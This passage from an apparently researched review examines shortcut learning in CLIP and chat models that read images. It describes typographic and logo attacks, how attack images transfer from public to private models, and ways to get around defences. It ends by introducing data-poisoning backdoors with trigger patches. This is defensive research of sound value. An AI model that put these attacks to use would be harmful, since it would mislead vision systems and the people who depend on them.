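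| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 73.1% | 56.6% | 16.5 |
| LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |

For DFN-2B, a network trained to filter data selected about two billion image-text pairs from the web. The CLIP model trained on DFN-2B matches the ImageNet classifier on the easy photographs but falls 4.4 points behind on the hard ones. The CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which had a looser filter, is worse on both groups, and its drop from the easy to the hard photographs is twice the classifier's.

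The ImageNet classifier has an advantage, though, because it trained on these labels, with about 1,300 photographs per class, and can give no other answers. CLIP has to work from the class names, and some of them mention the easy background. ImageNet calls the polar bear "ice bear", and CLIP recognizes the "water snake" and "water ouzel" classes more easily against water. The word "ice" in a description probably raises the score of a snowy picture whatever animal is in it.

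The wording of the prompts affects these results. Wang and colleagues described each class with "A photo of" and its name. When they averaged 80 templates instead, as OpenAI does, the DFN-2B model scored 85.2% on the easy photographs and 74.3% on the hard ones. That drop of 10.9 points exceeds the ImageNet classifier's by less than a point. The LAION-2B model still dropped by 15.9 points.

Larger CLIP models trained on well-filtered data beat the comparable ImageNet classifier even with the single template. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp-1B scored 89.3% and 79.9%, and one trained on DFN-2B scored 90.8% and 80.6%, compared with 83.7% and 72.7% for the ImageNet-trained ViT-L/16. So the finding that ImageNet classifiers resist these backgrounds better holds for many of the CLIP models tested, but not for the best ones.

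### A test chosen to make CLIP fail

A more basic objection is that Wang and colleagues chose the animals and backgrounds because a CLIP model failed on them. Any model is likely to do badly on images selected for its own mistakes, and the model used for the selection had the largest drop in the study, 30.2 points. Each group has only about 130 to 160 photographs per animal, so choosing the best and worst backgrounds also captures some chance variation. The hard photographs may also be harder for reasons other than background. For instance, a flamingo against the sky is probably flying, which changes its shape.

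Wang and colleagues reply that they wanted to test CLIP's own shortcuts, since earlier tests had targeted those of ImageNet classifiers. To check their method, they repeated the selection with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in place of CLIP. The table shows the drop in points for the same ViT-B/16 models on each version.

| Training data for ViT-B/16 | Backgrounds chosen using CLIP | Backgrounds chosen using an ImageNet classifier |
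|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, with labels | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| DataComp-1B | 16.1 | 16.2 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| LAION-2B | 20.0 | 16.5 |

The new selection reverses the ranking, moving the ImageNet classifier from the smallest drop to the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that spurious features differ with the kind of training data and that each kind of model needs its own test.

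Apart from the LAION-2B model, the CLIP models lose about as much on backgrounds chosen against ImageNet classifiers as on backgrounds chosen against CLIP. This suggests, though the paper doesn't discuss it, that much of their loss comes from backgrounds that mislead both kinds of model. In both versions, for example, vultures were easier against the sky and harder in trees. Averaged over the two versions, the drop is about the same for the ImageNet classifier trained on labels (14.2 points) and the DFN-2B model trained on well-filtered captions (14.5), but larger for the LAION-2B model (18.3).

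This is weaker than the paper's main claim, but it still matters for security. An attacker who can query a model can choose backgrounds that mislead it, as Wang and colleagues did, and both kinds of model lose a lot of accuracy on backgrounds chosen this way.

### Shortcuts that come with the labels

CLIP resists some of ImageNet's shortcuts better than a classifier trained on labels. *From What to How* (Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues, 2025) compared zero-shot classification from text descriptions with a linear classifier trained with labels on CLIP's image embeddings. Both methods used embeddings from the same CLIP image networks, so any difference between them comes from the last step.

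They looked for failures with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. Many of these features respond to one recognisable thing, such as clip art. For each ImageNet class, they measured how much each feature normally adds to the match between an image and the class name. They then took images that CLIP confidently but wrongly matched to that name, and flagged any feature whose contribution was more than three standard deviations above normal.

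This revealed more than 220 failures of four kinds: names with two meanings, such as "crane"; compound names, such as "Egyptian cat"; printed words in the image; and objects or settings that often accompany the class. Dreyer and colleagues then tested how well each method ranks true images of a class above misleading ones. Text descriptions did better than the linear classifier on accompanying objects and settings, but considerably worse on ambiguous names and printed words. Larger CLIP models did better overall, and longer descriptions helped most against printed words.

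The test for accompanying features included 50 known cases from *Spurious Features Everywhere*, which had selected them because ImageNet classifiers failed on them. The researchers found the ambiguous names and printed words by searching for failures of the text descriptions. The comparison shows that the two methods have different weaknesses, but here too the size of the difference partly reflects how the researchers found the examples.

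Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to recognise melanoma from the embeddings of a CLIP model for skin images. It learned to treat a red tint as a sign that a lesion wasn't melanoma. Adding red to the test images lowered its accuracy on melanomas from 80.5% to 59.9% and raised its accuracy on other lesions from 68.1% to 82.8%. When the researchers randomly varied the redness feature during training, the drop in melanoma accuracy shrank from about 21 points to 5. Many developers train their own classifiers on CLIP embeddings, and these classifiers can pick up shortcuts from a small labelled dataset in addition to any that CLIP learned from the web.

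### A survey of 194 models

CounterAnimal covers a few dozen models and one kind of shortcut. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) is the largest comparison so far, covering 194 OpenCLIP models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models were trained on 24 datasets of 13 million to 12.8 billion examples each.

They used two tests with known groups. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to tell whether a person's hair is blonde. The spurious feature is gender, since few of the blonde celebrities are men. In UrbanCars, the task is to tell whether a car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a pickup. The images are composites in which the background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow, may each match the car type or not. Two car types, two backgrounds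 and two kinds of object make eight groups.

The table shows Spearman correlations, which compare rankings. A value of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Dataset size | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models are more accurate on ImageNet, but model size is almost unrelated to worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars. Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differ only in size. Across 26 such comparisons, the larger model scored an average of 2.6 points higher on ImageNet and 4.2 points lower on UrbanCars. The UrbanCars results were very uneven, with the larger model doing better 12 times and worse 13 times.

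The CelebA results are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues found that CLIP hadn't learned the link between gender and hair colour that classifiers trained on CelebA pick up. If so, the worst-group score mostly reflects how well a model classifies hair colour in general, which would explain why its correlation with ImageNet accuracy is 0.68, compared with only 0.27 for UrbanCars.

### Whether curation explains the best result

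Sarridis and colleagues credit curated data for much of the models' robustness. Their main evidence is a comparison of two datasets of similar size. Models trained on DFNDR-2B, which they class as curated, average 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for models trained on "CommonCrawl-2.5B", which they call unfiltered. They describe the 25-point gap as "attributable to curation alone".

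"CommonCrawl-2.5B" was very probably filtered, although the study classes it as unfiltered. The study separately lists MetaCLIP datasets of 400 million and 5.4 billion pairs and a later MetaCLIP2 dataset, but not MetaCLIP's dataset of 2.5 billion pairs, which is exactly the same size as this one. The largest model trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B scores 80.9% on ImageNet, slightly above the largest trained on LAION-2B. Models trained on CommonPool, which the study also classes as unfiltered, average 54.0% with a billion pairs and 74.7% with 12.8 billion, so it is hard to see how a model trained on raw web data could reach 80.9%. If the CommonCrawl-2.5B models are MetaCLIP's, their developers selected and balanced the pairs using a list of concepts, and the comparison is between two curated datasets.

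Curation also isn't the only difference. DFNDR-2B supplements the web pairs with the outputs of stronger models, which its developers call dataset reinforcement. The dataset comes from work on MobileCLIP2, a family of compact models with their own network design. DFN-2B uses the same filtering approach without the reinforcement, and models trained on it average 62.8%, about the same as LAION-2B's 62.2%. So about 16 points of the 25-point gap are between two datasets that both had DFN filtering.

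The averages also mix models of different sizes. Among CLIP models with a ViT-B/16, training on the supposedly unfiltered dataset gives 70.8%, compared with 67.2% for LAION-2B and 61.2% for DataComp-1B. That dataset's average is low because its larger models score 48.0%, 26.8% and 55.6%.

CounterAnimal gives somewhat better support for filtering. At both ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/14, models trained on DFN-2B and DataComp-1B had smaller drops in accuracy than those trained on LAION-2B. They were also more accurate on the easy photographs, so the smaller drops may be part of a general improvement. Released models differ in too many ways to show whether filtering caused the smaller drops. Testing that requires training the same model on filtered and unfiltered versions of one pool.

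### Larger models and more data

Wang and colleagues found that larger models rely less on backgrounds and that more data barely helps. Sarridis and colleagues found the opposite: data size predicts robustness and model size doesn't. Both studies tested the same four sizes of CLIP model trained on LAION-2B:

| Image network, smallest first | CounterAnimal, hard photographs | CounterAnimal drop | UrbanCars, worst group |
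|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L/14 | 66.3% | 16.0 | 72.8% |
| ViT-H/14 | 73.1% | 12.6 | 48.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 73.3% | 13.5 | 70.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 77.0% | 10.6 | 78.4% |

Scores on CounterAnimal improve fairly steadily with size. The UrbanCars score falls by 24 points from the first model to the second, then recovers. Chance could explain some of this fall but not all of it, because the UrbanCars scores reported for individual models are all multiples of 0.8, which implies 125 images per group and a standard error of about four points.

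The choice of metric probably explains more. Suppose a model ignores the background and the second object but favours the answer "urban", so that it recognises 95% of urban cars and 50% of country cars in every setting. Its worst-group accuracy is 50%, although moving a car to a new background never changes its answer. CounterAnimal compares the same animal on two backgrounds, so this model would show no drop. With only two possible answers, a slight preference for one set of descriptions can change the worst-group score a lot. That may be why models within two points of each other on ImageNet range from 31.2% to 86.4% on UrbanCars. When Sarridis and colleagues changed the descriptions to the 80 ImageNet templates, the correlation with model size rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

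The tests also contain different shortcuts. Sarridis and colleagues split the UrbanCars images by what contradicts the car and calculated the correlations again.

| What contradicts the car | Correlation with model size | Correlation with dataset size |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Background | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Second object | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.16 | 0.54 |

Larger models do better almost as reliably when only the background is misleading as when nothing is, which agrees with CounterAnimal. The benefit of size shrinks when a misleading second object appears with the car. This may be because larger models are better at recognising a small cow or traffic light, and so are more affected by it, but the study doesn't test this explanation.

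The disagreement about data comes largely from which models each study included. Some of the 194 models were trained on only 13 million CommonPool pairs and score 3.8% on ImageNet and 21.2% on the worst UrbanCars group. Including such weak models strengthens any correlation with dataset size. Among large datasets, the benefit of more data mostly disappears. Going from LAION-400M to LAION-2B raises the average UrbanCars score from 60.3% to 62.2%, and going from one billion to 12.8 billion CommonPool pairs lowers it from 62.0% to 60.8%. In CounterAnimal, moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B reduces the ViT-B/16's drop from 20.9 points to 20.0.

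The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Very small datasets produce poor models, but beyond a few hundred million pairs, adding more data of the same kind does little to reduce these shortcuts, as the linear theory predicts for systematic associations. Larger models handle misleading backgrounds better, but size doesn't help with every shortcut.

### Associations nobody thought to test

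All these tests start from a suspected feature, such as a background or gender. In *SPELUNKA*, Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) search for associations without choosing a feature in advance. They give a model a query such as "person" and a set of images that all fit it. The model ranks the images by how well they match the query. A captioning model then describes every image, and a language model lists the things mentioned in the captions. If smiling faces are more common among the top-ranked images than in the whole set, the ranking model associates smiling with the query.

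The captioning model makes mistakes of its own, but these needn't reverse the result. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that it mentions a feature that is present and $\beta$ the probability that it mentions one that is absent. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the feature's share of the top-ranked images and its share of the whole set, then on average

$$\Delta_{\text{observed}} = (\alpha-\beta)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

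Suppose 60% of the top-ranked faces are smiling, compared with 40% of all faces, and the captioner mentions 70% of real smiles ($\alpha$) and invents smiles on 10% of other faces ($\beta$). The captions then mention smiles for 46% of the top-ranked faces and 34% of all faces, a difference of 12 points instead of 20. The difference has the right sign as long as $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta$. This assumes that the captioner's error rates are the same in both sets, which might not be true if the captioner and the model under test have similar biases.

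Apple's image model AIMv2 had the strongest associations for the query "person". In a set of face photographs, Asian women's share of its top-ranked images was 18.7 percentage points higher than their share of the whole set, and Asian men's was 16.9 points higher. The effects in the CLIP models were smaller. Parent and colleagues repeated the search on a second set of faces, and 14 of the 15 associations they could compare kept their direction, though some nearly vanished. The exception was in a CLIP model trained on LAION-2B, which ranked smiling faces lower in one set and slightly higher in the other.

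Most of these associations would not help make a model report the wrong object, but they could still affect whose pictures an image search returns first. Checking accuracy would not reveal the problem, because all the photographs show people.

### Chat models that read images

Many people now use image models through chat assistants, which connect an image network to a large language model. The image network is often CLIP's, so the assistant could inherit CLIP's shortcuts. Wang and colleagues tested two early open models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, on CounterAnimal. They asked each model what the main object in the image was. From the 20 class names most easily confused with the animal, they took the one to which the model assigned the highest probability as its answer.

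| Model, 20 possible answers | Easy | Hard | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 48.0% | 39.7% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 40.1% | 30.1% | 25% |
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 | 86.4% | 72.1% | 17% |

The chat models' accuracy drops by fewer points than CLIP's, but only because it starts much lower. As a share of their starting accuracy, they lose at least as much. The models did much worse when Wang and colleagues asked about one animal at a time (for example, "Is there a vulture in the image?"), because they often answered yes when the animal was absent.

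*Partition-Aware Unlearning* examines this tendency in newer models using everyday photographs. An object and its usual surroundings are each either present or absent, and the model has to determine whether the object is there.

| Model | Overall accuracy | Worst of the four groups |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 54.4% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.7% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 59.8% | 47.5% |

Guessing would score 50% on yes-or-no questions, so all three models do worse than chance on one of the groups. The newest, Qwen3.5, isn't consistently better. It scores 60.1% on MM-SpuBench, a separate test of spurious features, while Qwen3-VL scores 73.8%. These are small open models with seven to nine billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind leading chat services.

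A further test removes the object and keeps its surroundings. The paper's baseline model still reported the object in 56% to 65% of these images, depending on how the researchers had made them. The paper's results on POPE imply that the three models wrongly say yes to 19% to 23% of questions about absent objects chosen at random. The images differ, so the comparison is rough, but familiar surroundings seem to make a false report more than twice as likely. The paper's figures need some caution, because it gives LLaVA-1.6 an accuracy of 48.6% on part of the AMBER benchmark but an F1 score of 87.0% on the yes-or-no questions in the full version, and the choice of subset is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

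The researchers then trained the models to stop reporting objects based on their surroundings alone, using separate examples where the object is missing and where it appears without its usual setting. False reports fell to between 12% and 23%. For LLaVA-1.6, fewer than 1% of the answers on three benchmarks changed from right to wrong. As with Waterbirds, this method depends on knowing which surroundings go with which object. The researchers had a language model propose these pairings, so the training can only correct associations that the language model suggested.

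## Attacks that use associations the model has already learned

An attacker who can show a picture to a trained model doesn't need to alter its training data. In 2021, Goh, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI attached a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* introduced the term "typographic attack" for placing misleading words in an image so that the model identifies the words instead of the object. Researchers have since tested such attacks on more than a hundred models, extended them to logos, and tried to make trained models ignore misleading text.

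### Why a written word can outweigh the object

About a third of the captions in LAION-2B are parrot captions, which repeat text that appears in the image. Training on them teaches the image encoder to place a picture that contains the written word "taxi" near texts that contain the same word. In zero-shot classification, one of those texts is the class description "a photo of a taxi", so the written word can raise the score for that class even when the picture shows no taxi.

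A small rise is enough to change the answer. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, show a clock beside a note reading "taxi", for which a model gives "taxi" a probability of 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. At a temperature of 0.01, the value in OpenAI's released CLIP, those probabilities correspond to a difference in cosine similarity of

$$0.01 \times \ln\frac{0.876}{0.124} \approx 0.02$$

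When Lin and colleagues painted over the words in LAION-2B images, the average CLIP score fell by 0.029 more than in their control. The images are different, but the comparison suggests that printed text normally adds enough to the score to reverse a choice between two classes.

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for the parts of the network that process written words. They wrote wrong class names on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. They then trained two simple classifiers at each layer of several CLIP models, one to predict the object and one to predict the written word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually across layers. Accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then jumped, and exceeded 99% at the last layer.

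The jump followed a few attention heads that focus on text. Attention heads carry information between image patches and into the class token, an extra slot that the model uses to compute the image's embedding. In the smallest model, the head most focused on text also responded to watermarks and copyright tags in ordinary ImageNet pictures.

This explains how the attack works inside the network, but it doesn't prove that parrot captions are the cause. Westerhoff and colleagues' tests provide more direct evidence. The same network scored from 68% to 92% under attack when trained on web datasets with different filtering, though those datasets also differ in size.

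### Handwritten notes beside everyday objects

SCAM consists of 1,162 photographs that nine people took with different phones, indoors and outdoors. Each shows an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated English word. The set covers 660 object names and 206 attack words, including some relevant to driving, such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". Westerhoff and colleagues made two more versions of every photograph. In one, they covered the writing with the note's own colour. In the other, they put the word back in a standard computer font. The rest of the scene stays the same, so differences in accuracy come from the word.

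The model chooses between two answers, the object and the attack word. Random guessing would score 50%, and a lower score means the model picks the word more often than the object. This format favours the attacker because the misleading word is always an option, whereas a real application's list of classes may not include it.

Across 99 CLIP-style models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 points with the handwritten word and 36 points with the computer-font version. Thirteen of the models were trained on the small and medium versions of CommonPool and DataComp, and the handwritten word barely affected them, presumably because they had never learned to read. Without these 13, the average fall for handwriting is about 30 points. Six of the 13 chose the wrong answer for about a quarter of the photographs even with the word covered.

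| Model | Word covered | Handwritten word | Computer-font word |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14 at higher resolution | 99.2% | 33.9% | 26.4% |
| CLIP trained on LAION-2B, ViT-L/14 | 99.1% | 62.5% | 48.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% | 75.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 7 billion parameters | 97.5% | 58.4% | 61.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6, 34 billion parameters | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
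| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

The first three models classify by comparing embeddings, and the others are chat models that answer a written question. SigLIP, Google's variant of CLIP, scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking the texts in a batch.

OpenAI's CLIP models did worst, and eight of the nine predicted the written word more often than the object. Across all the CLIP-style models, model size made no clear difference, but a larger note lowered accuracy. Networks that divide the image into smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, perhaps because they can detect finer writing.

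Many studies add words with software because it takes less work than handwriting them. This is a reasonable substitute for CLIP-style models. Among those with over 90% accuracy on the covered notes, the computer-font word fooled the model in about 95% of the cases where the handwritten word did. For chat models, the figure was only 62%. Their average accuracy was similar with both kinds of word, but the two kinds often fooled them on different photographs.

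### Chat models and newer attacks

All the LLaVA models in SCAM use the encoder in the first row of the table, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at higher resolution. That encoder scored 34% by itself, while LLaVA scored 58% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 85% with a 34-billion-parameter one. A stronger language model apparently makes up for some of the encoder's weakness. But size alone doesn't explain the results, because Llama 3.2 Vision is larger than any of the LLaVA models and did worse than the largest of them.

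Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA with an encoder that loses about 25 points to handwritten words instead of 65, but this version was no more robust than the original. This is probably because LLaVA uses the features of individual patches, so a word can reach the language model even if it has little effect on the overall embedding. Telling the chat models not to be fooled by typographic attacks made little difference either.

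By August 2026, some small chat models performed well on the handwritten notes. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested four models on SCAM and on two harder sets, SceneTAP and SELF. SceneTAP uses text planned to fit naturally into the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model writes misleading text for each picture.

| Accuracy under attack | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
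| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |

Some of these errors would occur without an attack. On a sample drawn equally from the three sets, the first two models averaged 89% on clean images and 57% on attacked ones. Still, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from almost perfect on SCAM to just over half on SELF. A high SCAM score therefore shows that a model resists a single unrelated word, but text written for the picture can still mislead it.

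*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested the newest models in these studies, including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. The researchers overlaid two texts in each of 300 images, one in sharp outlines and one in soft shading. At full resolution, people read the shaded text correctly 96% of the time, while no model exceeded 1%, even with instructions on where to look. When the researchers shrank the images until the outlines disappeared, the models read 94% to 100% of the shaded texts. People and models can thus read different messages in the same image. But the task was to transcribe text, so the results don't show whether these models would mistake a clock for a taxi.

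### Logos and words that don't match the class

A typographic attack usually spells out a class name in the image, so a defender can look for class names. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) investigated whether less obvious additions also work. They collected about 87,000 logos, symbols and pieces of text from Conceptual 12M, excluded text that exactly matched a class name, and tested which ones pushed a model towards a given answer. The tasks included judging a person's age, whether someone is smiling, the model of an aircraft and the country where a photograph was taken.

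Many of the effective additions are understandably linked to the class. For "Japan", they include red-and-white designs like the flag, a logo reading "Japan Cloud" and the string "J^P^N". For "senior", they include medical symbols, the word "retirement" and the misspelling "senors". The misspellings are similar to ordinary typographic attacks, but a filter that searches for exact class names would miss them.

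A pasted logo could also cause an error simply by hiding something important. To rule this out, Qraitem and colleagues covered the same area with a plain mask and kept only the images that the model still classified correctly. Let $x_i^a$ be image $i$ with the addition and $c^*$ the class the attacker wants. Over the $N$ images that pass the check, the success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i^a)=c^*\big]$$

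where $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the model $f$ gives the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise. If the mask alone causes errors on 200 of 1,000 images and the addition produces the attacker's answer on 600 of the other 800, the success rate is 75%. The measure is strict for a task with many countries, because an addition that merely confuses the model would produce scattered answers. In a two-way task such as smiling or not, every error counts as a success.

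Adding text was most effective, followed by adding graphics that contained text, then graphics without any. Success rates reached 90%, and combining text with graphics brought some close to 100%. OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable, while SigLIP and LLaVA did moderately better. Larger image encoders were more vulnerable to text, which Qraitem and colleagues attribute to their better ability to read it. SCAM found no relationship between size and vulnerability, but it compared many models that also differed in their training data.

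Additions chosen for one model often worked on another, with up to 90% effectiveness. Effectiveness dropped most when the second model was SigLIP. An attacker could therefore prepare an image using a public model and use it against a private one. The transfer also suggests that the models learned similar associations, as expected from similar web data. This evidence is indirect because the experiments don't measure how often a particular logo and word occur together in the training data.

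Qraitem and colleagues then tried giving the models more information. For CLIP, they added a description of the logo or text to the class descriptions, and they asked LLaVA to describe any such additions itself. This lowered the attacks' success rate by up to 15% compared with standard prompts, and it helped least against graphics without text. Lu and colleagues tested the same idea on their four chat models. It corrected only 19% to 29% of the errors that attacks had caused, and it turned 2% to 13% of correct answers into wrong ones.

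### Adversarial noise and ImageNet classifiers

These attacks differ from the better-known kind that adds carefully computed noise to an image. For an image $x$ with label $y$, that attack looks for a change $\delta$ to the pixels that makes the model's loss $L$ as large as possible, while keeping every pixel within a small distance $\epsilon$ of its original value:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\leq\epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)$$

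Attackers usually create adversarial noise by calculating the model's gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel. This noise can fool image classifiers in general, including those trained on ImageNet, so the weakness isn't specific to models trained on captions. A typographic attack uses readable words, which an attacker can write by hand without access to the model's internals.

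A typographic attack also depends more on the meaning of the text than on its exact pixels. Lu and colleagues altered the misleading text in 600 images in ten ways. Five of the alterations, such as blurring the text or changing its font, kept the wording and raised average accuracy from 57% to 65%. The other five changed or removed the meaning and raised average accuracy to 87%, close to the 89% on clean images. Two of those five removed the text altogether, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of meaning. In a separate test, however, replacing the misleading text with words unrelated to the question or the picture also brought accuracy close to the clean level.

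An ImageNet classifier is much less likely than CLIP to connect written words with classes, because its training labels are category numbers and hardly any of its images require reading. If someone writes "taxi" beside a clock, the labels haven't taught the classifier to link that word to its taxi class. An attacker could exploit other shortcuts the classifier has learned, such as the Chinese watermarks on "carton" images. But this requires finding a separate pattern for each class, whereas the class name is often enough to fool CLIP.

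None of these attack studies tested ImageNet classifiers on handwritten notes, so this contrast remains an inference, but two findings support it. Dreyer and colleagues found that misleading printed words caused fewer mistakes when a classifier trained on labels replaced the text descriptions, even though the CLIP image encoder stayed the same. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that pictures sharing a printed word lie close together in CLIP's embedding space, but apparently not in that of DINOv2, a network trained on images alone. A measure they had built on CLIP's embeddings failed on images containing only a few different words and recovered when they switched to DINOv2.

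Some shortcuts involving writing also affect models trained without captions. Qraitem and colleagues cite earlier work that found the link between Chinese characters and "carton" in both large image-text models and an ordinary ResNet-50. Training on captions therefore makes a new and convenient kind of attack possible, but doesn't necessarily prevent the older ones.

### Switching off the parts that read

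If a few attention heads process most of the text in an image, a developer can switch them off without retraining the model. Dyslexify first ranks the heads by the share of their attention to the image that falls on patches containing text. Starting from the top of the list, it then stops one head at a time from writing to the class token, and leaves a head off only if this improves accuracy on images with misleading words. The procedure ends before accuracy on ordinary images falls by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row bring no improvement. In the smallest model, it switches off 8 of 144 heads.

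Hufe and colleagues compared this with a simpler defence, in which software detects and blurs text in the image. The table gives accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes with a wrong class name written on each picture.

| | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H | ViT-G | ViT-bigG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.9% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 46.7% | 61.9% |
| Dyslexify | 66.8% | 72.2% | 75.3% | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Blurring detected text | 68.5% | 75.1% | 80.0% | 79.6% | 80.8% |

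Blurring did better at every size and changed accuracy on the unaltered pictures by at most 0.3 points. But the software has to process every new image, whereas Dyslexify changes the model once and adds no work afterwards.

Dyslexify considerably reduces a model's ability to read text when reading is the task. When Hufe and colleagues gave the models pictures of words and a short list of possible answers, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the largest one's from 74.8% to 54.5%. They recommend the altered models only where misleading text is a greater danger than losing the ability to read, as with a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions. On one set of images, misleading labels lowered that model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%.

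They didn't test attacks designed to get around the defence, arguing that one can't calculate gradients for a choice of words. That is a weak reason, because Qraitem and colleagues found effective words and logos without gradients, by checking the model's answers. An attacker could do the same with a defended model.

In their work on typographic circuits, Liu and colleagues chose the heads differently. They trained a sparse network to break each head's output into simpler features, then looked at the images that activate each feature most. For a duck feature, these images look alike, but for a writing feature they are unrelated except that they all contain text. A head with many writing features probably handles reading. For a second measure, they added text to the edge of unlabelled images and calculated how strongly the text patches contribute to each feature.

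The next table averages results over five CLIP models. The last three columns are for collections of images with misleading words, many of them written on sticky notes. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra token that goes before each class name.

| Defence | Clean images | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
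| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Heads chosen by contribution of text | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% |
| Heads chosen by image similarity, off only when unusually active | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

The new methods clearly outperformed Dyslexify on the first two collections. PAINT has only 110 images, so the differences between the later methods on it could be due to chance. Choosing heads by image similarity lowered the largest model's score on clean images by about 3 points. Switching a head off only when its output is unusually strong reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

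This last version does not affect pictures without text, but it probably suppresses accurate text, such as a shop's real sign, along with misleading text. Liu and colleagues found that scrambled letters can be used to identify almost the same heads as real words in a smaller model, and broadly similar ones in a larger model, so these heads seem to respond to the presence of writing, whether or not it is accurate.

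### Editing the text before a chat model answers

Chat models are harder to protect this way because they usually use information from all the patches, and many have no class token. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), the same group therefore blanked the entire output of the heads they had identified in the chat models' image encoders. This substantially improved the models' answers to questions about attacked images, but it requires access to the models' internals, which users of commercial services don't have.

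QuISE doesn't change the model. It prompts the model to identify text in the picture that might affect the answer, then makes two copies of the picture in which different, irrelevant words replace that text. If the model gives the same valid answer for both copies, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the model's answer for the original picture. For a clock beside a note reading "taxi", the copies might have "justice" and "rhythm" on the note, and the model would probably answer "clock" both times.

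On attacked images from SCAM, SceneTAP and SELF, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks had caused, and turned about 1% or less of the correct answers wrong. Overall accuracy rose from 46.8% to 78.0% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 72.7% to 85.8% for GPT-4.1-mini. With QuISE, three open models lost no accuracy on about 3,000 clean pictures of aircraft, food and ImageNet objects. However, QuISE needs several extra calls to the model for each answer, as well as software to find and replace the text.

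QuISE compares two edited copies of an image, which is meant to let the model still read text when a question requires it. If the question is what a sign says, the copies should produce different answers, and QuISE then uses the answer from the original image. On two sets of questions that require reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal performance, compared with 40% when Lu and colleagues used only one edited copy. The same rule leaves QuISE vulnerable to an attacker who replaces the sign itself. If someone asks which way the exit is and the only evidence is a false sign, the two copies are likely to produce different answers, and QuISE will return the answer based on the false sign.

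## Experiments that plant false image-caption pairs in the training data

A typographic attack depends on associations the model already has, whereas someone who can add pairs to the training data can create a new association and choose its effect. Carlini and Terzis tested this on CLIP with an attacker who can only insert a small number of image-text pairs and has no control over how the developer trains the model or what others later build on it.

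The experiments tested two attacks. Targeted poisoning makes the model give one specific image a wrong label chosen by the attacker. A backdoor makes the model give that label to any image containing a particular patch, called the trigger.

### Which encoder absorbs a false pair

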